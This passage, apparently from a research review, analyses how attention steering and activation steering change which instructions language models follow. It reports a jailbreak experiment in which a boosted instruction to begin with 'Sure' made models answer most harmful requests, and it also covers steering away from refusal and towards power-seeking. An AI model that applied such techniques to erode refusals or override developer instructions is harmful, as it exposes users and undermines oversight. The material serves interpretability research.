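| Emotion | 6 | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
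| AI persona | 4 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Jailbreaking | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 59.4 |
| Question answering | 2 | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Toxicity reduction | 1 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

InstABoost's only large advantage over SpotLight and PASTA was in jailbreaking, or getting a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. SpotLight did better on emotions, and no method beat the plain instruction on question answering or toxicity. The researchers also tuned the methods differently, choosing InstABoost's multiplier from a range of 1 to 20 and SpotLight's target from five values, but keeping PASTA's settings fixed.

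The jailbreaking result is the most relevant to conflicts between goals. The instruction told the model to begin with "Sure," and to answer even if the answer might be harmful. Without a boost it never worked. With InstABoost, the model gave harmful answers to 64% of requests from one dataset and 52% from another. (The best method that adds vectors to activations reached 80% and 43%.)

The model's tendency to refuse came from its training, so the prompt contained no safety rule that could lose attention to the boosted instruction. The boost may have strengthened the instruction to comply. It may also have taken attention from the words that reveal a request as harmful, much as filler did in Chen and colleagues' safety classifiers. Boosting a neutral sentence until it takes the same amount of attention from the request would help distinguish these explanations. If the model then complied with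 harmful requests, the loss of attention alone would be enough to weaken refusal.

### When the model neglects the request

Boosting attention to an instruction too strongly can make a model follow the instruction and ignore the question. Guardieiro and colleagues asked a model how it defines art and told it to answer sadly. With a SpotLight target of 0.2, the reply was gloomy but discussed art. With a target of 0.4, the model wrote only about its deep sadness. When InstABoost multiplied the instruction's unnormalised weight by 19, the model still discussed art.

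A model can follow an instruction to be sad and a request to define art at the same time, so the two don't conflict. The request loses attention because it shares a softmax with the instruction. This loss results from normalisation and isn't evidence that one goal has overridden another.

In a refusal test, Venkateswaran and Contractor told models to refuse a question if and only if it concerned one of several listed topics. When PASTA boosted attention to this instruction, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every benign question. Unless all those questions fell under the listed topics, the models were breaking the instruction. To follow a conditional instruction, a model has to use the request to check whether the condition holds. Raising SpotLight's target also made models refuse more of the harmful requests and answer fewer of the benign ones.

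Zhang and colleagues' results contain a similar failure. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a short biography and asked for the person's occupation in JSON. Boosting attention to the instruction raised the share of replies in valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share that were valid and named the right occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. Accuracy among the valid replies therefore fell from 87% to 20%. GPT-J usually produced the requested format but largely stopped using the biography to fill it in. The same method reduced LLaMA-7B's accuracy among valid replies much less, from 92% to 88%.

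Normalisation alone doesn't explain why SpotLight made the model ignore the request more than InstABoost did, because InstABoost can reduce the request's attention weight by more. With a target of 0.4, SpotLight reduces that weight by at most 29% in any head. InstABoost with a multiplier of 19 reduces it by 47% in a head where the instruction starts with a 0.05 share of attention, and by 82% where it starts with 0.25.

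The difference probably comes from heads that had barely attended to the instruction. SpotLight gives the instruction more than a quarter of the attention in those heads, including any that had been nearly inactive because they attended mostly to a sink, while InstABoost leaves them almost unchanged. If heads throughout the network begin to copy the instruction, its effect can overwhelm that of the request, even though the request keeps most of the attention it had.

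### Where the extra attention comes from

In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) measured which tokens lose attention when an experimenter boosts others. Audio language models listened to six people speaking in turn and then had to describe what one of them talked about. They described the right speaker in only 6% to 16% of trials, below the 16.7% expected from guessing. In 100 heads, Das then added a constant B to the attention scores of one speaker's tokens and subtracted B from those of the other five speakers' tokens. With this change, the models described the chosen speaker in 90.7% to 99.0% of trials.

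With B = 2, 82% of the attention the chosen speaker gained came from the other speakers. With B = 5, only 17% did, while 42% came from the text of the prompt and 41% from the attention sink. Subtracting 5 from a score divides the token's unnormalised weight by 148, so the other speakers had almost no attention left to lose. Comparing only the speakers would therefore miss most of the attention that the stronger boost displaced.

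Das could make the model describe any of the speakers by shifting the model's attention, even though the speakers weren't giving it instructions and none had priority over the others. Being able to switch which text determines the output therefore doesn't show that the model was weighing the texts against each other.

Das also found that the heads that give a text the most attention aren't always the ones that control its influence. Das ranked heads by how much attention they gave the speaker in question and, separately, by how much of their attention to the audio moved when the question changed. In Ultravox, one of the three audio models, the two rankings shared only four of their top 100 heads. Boosting the top 100 from the first ranking produced the chosen speaker in 1.7% of trials, compared with 99.0% for the second. The rankings overlapped more in the other two models, where boosting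 either set was effective.

### Changing values instead of attention

Freezing attention would undo the boost from attention steering, so steering needs a different control. One possibility is V-Steer, Zeng and colleagues' own method. It selects heads where a lower-priority instruction contributes more to the first word of the reply than a higher-priority one. In those heads, it lengthens the value vectors of the higher-priority instruction and shortens those of the lower-priority one. The attention weights in an edited head stay the same, so the edit doesn't shift that head's attention from one instruction to the other.

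This was enough to reverse the outcome of many conflicts. In one set of prompts, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt over a conflicting user instruction in 6.8% of cases, and V-Steer raised this to 83.5%. In another set, it raised Llama 3.1 70B's rate from 4.9% to 92.0%. V-Steer also worked against stated authority in prompts where both instructions were in the user's message and the wording ranked one higher, such as a CEO's request over an intern's. Llama 3.1 8B followed the higher-ranking instruction in 42.1% of cases without V-Steer, and in 14.9% when V-Steer strengthened the lower-ranking instruction and weakened the other.

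In the earlier example, where instructions A and B each have an attention weight of 0.25, multiplying A's value vector by 4 has the same effect on the output as raising A's weight to 1.0 while leaving B's at 0.25. A fourfold attention boost instead gives A a weight of 0.571 and B a weight of 0.143. Both kinds of steering quadruple A's influence relative to B's. The only difference is that the softmax divides the head's whole output by 1.75 when attention is boosted.

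An experimenter could apply both kinds of boost to the same tokens in the same heads, with the same multiplier. If A gained equally over B in both runs, competition for attention in those heads would not be needed to explain the effect. If only the attention boost made the model follow the user's request less well, normalisation would be the likely cause. Zeng and colleagues report that V-Steer works better than attention steering, but that result isolates the effect of normalisation only if both methods used the same heads and multipliers.

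### Whether attention settled the original conflict

Guardieiro and colleagues describe attention as mediating the competition between rules, and this is well supported. Their theory predicts that a boost provides protection but leads to neglect if it is too strong, and the experiments found both effects. Zeng and colleagues add an example from an unmodified model that was about to begin its reply in French, against the system prompt. Its attention concentrated on the user's instruction, especially in later layers, and they conclude that attention "in part" mediates such failures. However, this is a single example, and an earlier computation could have determined the language and directed attention accordingly.

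The steering experiments show that changing attention can change which text the model follows, but not that attention determined the outcome before the intervention. Caffeine can keep a tired person awake even if a lack of caffeine isn't why they're tired. V-Steer produces similar reversals by changing value vectors, so the success of either method isn't enough to identify the original cause of a failure.

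PASTA multiplies the instruction's unnormalised weight by 100 in the selected heads, which may be far outside the range that occurs naturally. A more informative experiment would compare conversations where the model follows instruction A with similar ones where it doesn't, measuring A's share of attention before the first word of the reply. The experimenter would then raise A's share in the failures only to the level seen in the successes. If that reversed most of the failures, the difference in attention would be a plausible cause of them. If reversing them took a much larger boost, the boost would probably be overpowering some other cause.

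The theory also leaves out how a model might give one instruction priority. Without a boost, every applicable rule gets the same attention, whether it comes from a developer or a user. This doesn't fit gpt-oss, which followed a policy more often in formatting tasks when the policy was in the developer message. The theory could explain this if training had taught the model its own version of B for privileged instructions, which would be arbitration through attention scores. One could test for this by measuring whether the same words at the same position get higher attention scores when the markers around them identify a developer instead of a user.

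## Experiments that change internal activations

Activation steering intervenes earlier than attention steering, by adding a vector to the residual stream. The vector changes the queries, keys and values of every later head and the inputs of every later MLP, so it can strengthen one behaviour and weaken another without changing any attention weights. The share of the effect that passes through attention depends on where the vector is added and on the task, and results so far range from about a tenth to nearly all.

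### Queries, keys, values and MLPs

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, worked out what happens inside a head when an experimenter adds vectors to its queries, keys or values. Suppose steering adds a to the query, b to every key and u to every value. The attention score of token j becomes

(q + a) · (kⱼ + b) / √d = [q · kⱼ + a · kⱼ + (q + a) · b] / √d

The last term is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it. Only a · kⱼ, the match between the addition to the query and the token's original key, can move attention. The values are different. Because the new weights wⱼ′ still sum to one, the head's output becomes

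Σⱼ wⱼ′(vⱼ + u) = Σⱼ wⱼ′vⱼ + u

and u reaches the output in full, wherever the head attends.

Suppose three tokens have unnormalised weights of 2, 1 and 1, and a change to the query raises the second token's score by 1. The second token's share of attention rises from 0.25 to 0.48, and the first token's falls from 0.50 to 0.35. The tokens compete because their shares must sum to 1. For the same reason, a vector u added to every token's value contributes exactly u to the head's output both before and after the change.

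This depends on the experimenter steering every position equally. If only some tokens are steered, their keys change relative to the others', and those tokens gain or lose attention. Rotary position embeddings also make the key term vary with distance, though not with a token's content. In a model with a learned sink term, the weights on real tokens sum to less than one, so attention passes on u at reduced strength.

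Adding a steering vector could weaken the trace of an instruction that the experimenter never meant to change. This could happen through the MLPs, which process each position separately and so don't compare tokens. It could also happen through normalisation, because a large steering vector makes everything else in the residual stream relatively smaller.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found a vector that works mostly without passing through attention in the layer where it is added. They used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve a model's mathematical reasoning, then traced one through the final layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Adding it after that layer's attention heads, so that only the MLP and the output could use it, kept more than half of the improvement. Adding it to any single query or key projection did little, while adding it to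 one value projection recovered the rest. A vector they trained directly at the point after attention did equally well.

The result was less clear-cut in Llama 3.1 8B, where skipping attention kept about 70% of the gain and no single head accounted for the rest. There was also only one layer left to run, so a change in attention had little opportunity to matter. Most steering happens in the middle layers, where it can affect attention in many later layers.

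### Refusal steering with frozen attention

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, ran the frozen-attention control on vectors in the middle layers. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B both toward and away from refusal. They took fresh attention weights from an unsteered run for each new token, and also froze or removed other parts of the effect. The table shows how many percentage points the steering success rate fell, averaged over the three models and two tests.

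| What they froze or removed | Average loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8.8 | 3 to 15 |
| All value vectors | 64.0 | 47 to 96 |
| The vector's direct contribution to the values | 47.0 | 17 to 86 |
| The vector's direct contribution to MLP inputs | 45.2 | 23 to 76 |

The paper gives the first figure as a performance drop of 8.83%, but the underlying numbers are differences in percentage points. As a share of the steering effect, the loss is about 10%, assuming the unsteered models never refused harmless requests and always refused harmful ones. In the worst case, a Llama test, it is about 18%. Either way, moving attention contributes little to this effect compared with changing the values. The losses aren't shares of a whole, because they add up to more than 100 points even without the third row, which is part of the second. An MLP may depend on something the values supply,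 so blocking either one can stop the same effect.

A separate analysis by Cheng and colleagues supported the same conclusion. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the effect, and found that almost none of the most important connections led into queries or keys. About 10% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect.

This is less surprising given the algebra above. Cheng and colleagues added their vector at every position, so each head passed on the vector's direct contribution to the values regardless of the attention weights. That contribution accounts for 47 of the 64 points lost when they froze the values.

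The 8.8 points are also a net figure, because freezing removes any changes in attention that helped the steering along with any that worked against it. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, at one layer per model, and note that the finding may not hold for other behaviours.

Steering can change attention a great deal. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) compares attention maps in Gemma 2 2B, one of the models Cheng and colleagues used. A baseline steering vector sharply lowered the attention weights among the tokens of the user's instruction, while a vector applied only to the prompt changed them much less. These weren't the vectors used in the refusal study, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to infer that attention carries the steering effect just because the attention map changes.

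Ouro, a looped transformer that passes text through the same layers several times, gave the opposite result. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes steering it on questions that require following eight links in a graph. With full steering, it answered 251 of 256 questions correctly. Copying only the steered attention patterns into an unsteered run produced 248 correct answers, while copying only the steered values produced none. Putting unsteered patterns into a steered run also produced none.

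The difference probably comes from the task. The model has to read from the right token to follow a link, so a steering vector that selects the next step can hardly work without changing where the model attends. Pushing a model towards or away from refusal doesn't require it to find any particular token.

### Steering only the queries

Luo and colleagues steered only the queries, where a vector can act only by shifting attention between tokens. Removing the parts of the vector that distinguish between keys should therefore remove the steering effect. In their experiments, removing directions that accounted for as little as 20% of the variation among keys eliminated most of the effect.

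One concern about steering is that it damages a model's other abilities. In typical prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention from these focus tokens to the rest, and stronger steering moved more. In one maths problem, a model steered towards power-seeking wrote that the prompt didn't give the price of a pizza, although it did.

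Luo and colleagues' correction, SKOP, compares the keys of focus tokens with those of other tokens. In the 20% of heads most at risk, it removes the parts of the steering vector that act most strongly on the differences between them. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. A language model graded power-seeking from 1 to 4. The other columns are percentages on tests of maths, science questions, common sense and instruction following, averaged over all the steering tasks.

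| | Power-seeking | GSM8K | ARC | HellaSwag | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 75.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 26.2 |
| Queries | 2.55 | 22.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 11.5 |
| Queries, with SKOP | 2.51 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 25.0 |
| Residual stream | 2.49 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.5 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the steering and most of the other abilities. Luo and colleagues say it reduces the loss of ability by a factor of five to seven. On the four tests here, the average loss was 32.9 points without the correction and 4.1 with it, a factor of about eight.

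SKOP made large losses of attention from the focus tokens 3 to 10 times less frequent, and when Luo and colleagues tested the two parts of the steering vector separately, the part that SKOP removes caused most of the harm. These results are strong evidence that attention leaving the focus tokens causes most of the damage from query steering. But softmax competition isn't the only cause of that loss of attention. A changed query can lower a focus token's own score as well as raise the scores of other tokens, and the total weight on focus tokens doesn't distinguish between the two effects.

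Steering did more damage in long contexts. Luo and colleagues asked the model to retrieve a fact hidden in a long text while a steering vector made it put its reply in quotation marks. Without steering, accuracy fell from 100% at 1,000 tokens to 97.8% at 16,000. With query steering it fell from 99.5% to 72.6%, and with SKOP from 99.8% to 88.2%.

Dilution could explain the pattern. If a relevant token's score is 10 above each of the others and steering cuts this lead to 8, the token's weight falls from 0.96 to 0.75 in a text of 1,000 tokens, but from 0.58 to 0.16 in a text of 16,000. The same steering can therefore stop a head from retrieving the fact in a long text even if the head still retrieves it in a short one.

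The steering also weakened as the text got longer, with the share of replies in quotation marks falling from 88.5% at 1,000 tokens to 36.4% at 16,000. When the experimenters instead added a vector to the heads' whole input, which changes the values too, the share fell only to 65.8%. One would expect this smaller drop if part of the effect travelled through the values, where the length of the text doesn't dilute it. But changing the whole input damaged retrieval even more, leaving accuracy at 55.7%.

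### Why both findings can hold

Cheng and colleagues added their vector to the residual stream, where it could act through values and MLPs, and measured the behaviour they were steering. Luo and colleagues studied why steering weakened abilities they weren't trying to change, and added their vector to the queries, so that it could act only through attention. Attention may contribute little to a steered behaviour and still cause much of the damage to other abilities.

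It is not known whether that is true of residual-stream steering. Luo and colleagues found that it reduced performance even more than query steering did on three of the four tests, but they left the cause to future work. Cheng and colleagues measured refusal, not reasoning, in their frozen runs.

An experimenter could combine the two designs by steering the residual stream with attention weights frozen and giving the model the same maths problems. If the steered behaviour persisted and the maths scores recovered, attention weights would be responsible for the side effect but not the intended effect. If the scores stayed low, the cause would have to be in the values, the MLPs or normalisation. The steering strength would also need to match, because Luo and colleagues chose the strength that maximised the steered behaviour and applied most of their methods at every layer.

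The same reasoning applies to two instructions. If a vector strengthens instruction A and the model stops following instruction B, that could be a side effect of any of these routes. It need not involve competition for attention or a decision that A matters more.

### Tracing an attention score to pairs of features

Freezing attention can show whether a change in attention mattered, but not why the attention scores changed. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic address this by splitting each score into contributions from pairs of features. In their multiple-choice example, moving the "correct answer" feature changed the model's answer. The heads involved tended somewhat to attend to correct answers in any context, and did so more strongly when other features indicated a multiple-choice question. The researchers could only partly trace how the model had worked out which option was correct, because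 errors in their decomposition hid some of the inputs.

Another example from Kamath and colleagues comes closer to arbitration. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to say whether a banana is yellow. Some heads, which they call concordance heads, attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, while others, called discordance heads, did so when they didn't match. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side made the concordance heads attend less to "banana" and the discordance heads attend more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

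Here, the attention score itself compares the content at one position with the content at another. A head could in principle compare a user's request with a developer's rule in the same way, and the softmax would then be part of how the model chooses between them. Kamath and colleagues tested facts and sums, so whether any head does this for instructions remains open.

The feature pairs behind a token's score don't determine its share of attention, a limit that Kamath and colleagues acknowledge. If option B scores 5 and two other options each score 2, B gets 0.91 of the attention among the three. If one of the others rises to 5, B's share falls to 0.49, although the feature pairs behind B's score haven't changed.

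Kamath and colleagues suspect that later heads take over when earlier ones stop attending to a token. If so, an experiment that weakens a few heads and lets attention change will underestimate what those heads normally do. A frozen run prevents this compensation, along with any other change in attention.

### Reading and steering the outcome of a conflict

The best evidence for arbitration comes from a steering experiment by Balp-Straffon and colleagues. Their steering vector raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with the system prompt from 0.132 to 0.530 in four conflicts about format or wording, despite the model's strong tendency to follow the user. Their classifiers also predicted the outcome of conflicts in two other models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.95 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 in gpt-oss-20b. Guesses based only on the type and wording of the prompt reached 0.75 and 0.77. The researchers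 tested steering only in Llama.

The effective vector was the average of four directions, each from a classifier trained on one of the conflicts. At the same strength, the four directions used singly gave compliance of 0.11 to 0.26, and their average gave 0.395. Increasing the strength raised this to 0.530, and still stronger steering made the model repeat itself. (The researchers excluded broken replies from these rates. In one test of another vector, 98.3% of replies were repetition loops, yet the automatic checks still counted 27.6% as following the system prompt.)

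If a model used one general signal for "the system prompt wins" to settle conflicts, a classifier trained on one category of conflict should work on the others. Within a category, balanced accuracy averaged 0.68 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.65 for gpt-oss-20b, but on other categories it averaged 0.50 and 0.56, where chance is 0.50. These models may settle different kinds of conflict in different ways, or the classifiers may be picking up signs of particular outcomes, such as the model being about to write JSON.

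Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, provide a standard for deciding between such readings. They trained models to track a state through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited the activations so that a written state stood for a different one, without changing the visible text. The models applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the move, the prediction changed to match. The models were evidently using the edited value as a state in later computation, rather than just being pushed towards one answer.

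Ordinary steering vectors failed a weaker test. Shih and colleagues chose one language task for each of two models and found steering vectors that produced 54% and 82% of a reference effect. These vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations with and without proper examples of the task. When scaled down to that length, they had very little effect. Replacing the activation at the steered layer with the one from a prompt with proper examples produced less than 2% of the reference effect. Steering can therefore produce the right output without recreating the state that normally leads to it.

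Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran each conflict both ways round, which is close to the test with changed moves. If their vector represents "follow the system prompt", swapping the instructions between the system prompt and the user's message should swap the steered model's answer. It did so in two of the four conflicts, bulleted against numbered lists and "Hello" against "Greetings". In those two, compliance with the system prompt exceeded 0.65 in both arrangements, which a fixed push towards one format couldn't produce.

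In the other two conflicts, steering worked in only one arrangement. When the system prompt asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, compliance reached 0.85, but when the system prompt asked for JSON, compliance stayed at its minimum. A vector that simply favours plain English would produce the same result. In the conflict between past and present tense, compliance was 0.95 in one arrangement and did not improve in the other. Some of the apparent successes with tense were replies in the future tense, which the automatic check counted as present.

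The lists and greetings are therefore the better evidence that the vector's effect depends on where an instruction comes from. Even there, the system prompt always came first, so the vector might promote the earlier instruction regardless of its source. Adding the vector to the control prompts, in which both instructions are in the user's message, would test this.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues don't report a run with frozen attention, so their vector may work simply by moving attention to the system prompt. Cheng and colleagues' result for refusal is weak evidence here, because choosing between two instructions may depend much more than refusal does on which text the model attends to.

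An earlier experiment on the same model shows that steering can imitate a change of priority. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) also found that activations predict the outcome of a conflict, with most of the signal present by about layer 10. Zeng then tried to strengthen the system prompt with a vector based on prompts in which a majority backed one instruction. In a test question about the capital of China, one instruction asked for fewer than 5 words and the other for more than 30. Steering shortened the reply whichever instruction was in the system prompt.

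Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of role. A simpler explanation is that the vector shortens replies, since following the longer instruction more closely would have lengthened them. A random vector of the same size also shortened the reply in one of the two arrangements.

Zeng also measured how much the tokens of each instruction contributed, through the attention heads, to the output logit of the first word. In 25.6% of conflicts between system and user instructions, the two contributions had opposite signs, which Zeng treats as the model detecting a conflict. But opposite signs only require value vectors that push the logit in opposite directions, as they would for instructions to write in French and in English. The heads can add these contributions together without representing that they conflict.

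### Steering vectors that do not add up

Experimenters who want to change two behaviours at once often add two steering vectors, and the combination can fail in ways that resemble a struggle between goals. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, identify two causes that arise before the vectors reach any attention head. In Llama 3.2 3B, the vectors for some personality traits were up to 2.8 times as long as others at the same layer, so the longest dominated the sum. The directions also overlapped. The vectors for a concise and an expert tone had a cosine similarity of −0.45, and those for a casual and an empathetic tone had one of 0.46. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions.)

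If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of −0.45, their sum has a component of only 0.55 along each vector's direction. If the cosine is 0.46, the component is 1.46, which may be too much. If the cosine is −0.45 and the second vector is 2.8 times as long as the first, the component along the first direction is 1 − 1.26 = −0.26, so the sum moves the model away from the behaviour associated with the first vector.

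Adding both vectors shifts the stream by exactly the sum of their separate shifts, so they do not interact at this stage. The second vector alone moves the stream by −1.26 along the first direction. A full two-by-two experiment would include that condition, but an experimenter who compared the pair only with the first vector alone would conclude that the second had suppressed the first. Any interaction must arise later, in normalisation, attention, the MLPs or the measure of behaviour.

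Whether two steering vectors work together also depends on the layers and strengths at which they are added. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) combined a vector for the language of a reply with one for conciseness in four Llama and Qwen models. They added each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone, which was earlier for language than for conciseness. At the right layers and strengths, the two usually worked together, and they were close to orthogonal. They combined less reliably at later layers, where they overlapped more. At the latest layer tested, the language vector barely worked even on its own, so a failure there would not show whether the two vectors conflict.

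Kang and colleagues score each setting by the harmonic mean of its measures, which a single low value can pull down sharply. Three measures of 0.9 give a score of 0.9, but two of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give about 0.25. The score is therefore useful for finding settings that satisfy every aim, but poorly suited to testing whether two effects are additive.

The cosine between two vectors is symmetric, so overlap between directions can't explain every side effect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering one behaviour shifts others in systematic but "highly asymmetric" ways. How far a behaviour shifts depends mostly on that behaviour, while the direction of the shift depends on which behaviour the experimenter is steering.

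One possible reason is that the behaviours start at different probabilities. As in the earlier refusal example, the same change in log-odds shifts a probability of 0.5 much more than a probability of 0.02. A behaviour that starts near 0.5 would then look sensitive to almost any steering, even if it doesn't compete with the steered behaviour.

Unlike a transformer, the maze-solving network described earlier has no attention heads. Turner's two vectors had roughly additive effects there, but if they had interfered with each other, attention could not have been the cause. The simulated mouse still appeared to be in conflict between the cheese and the corner, so a network can seem to have conflicting goals even without a softmax over positions.
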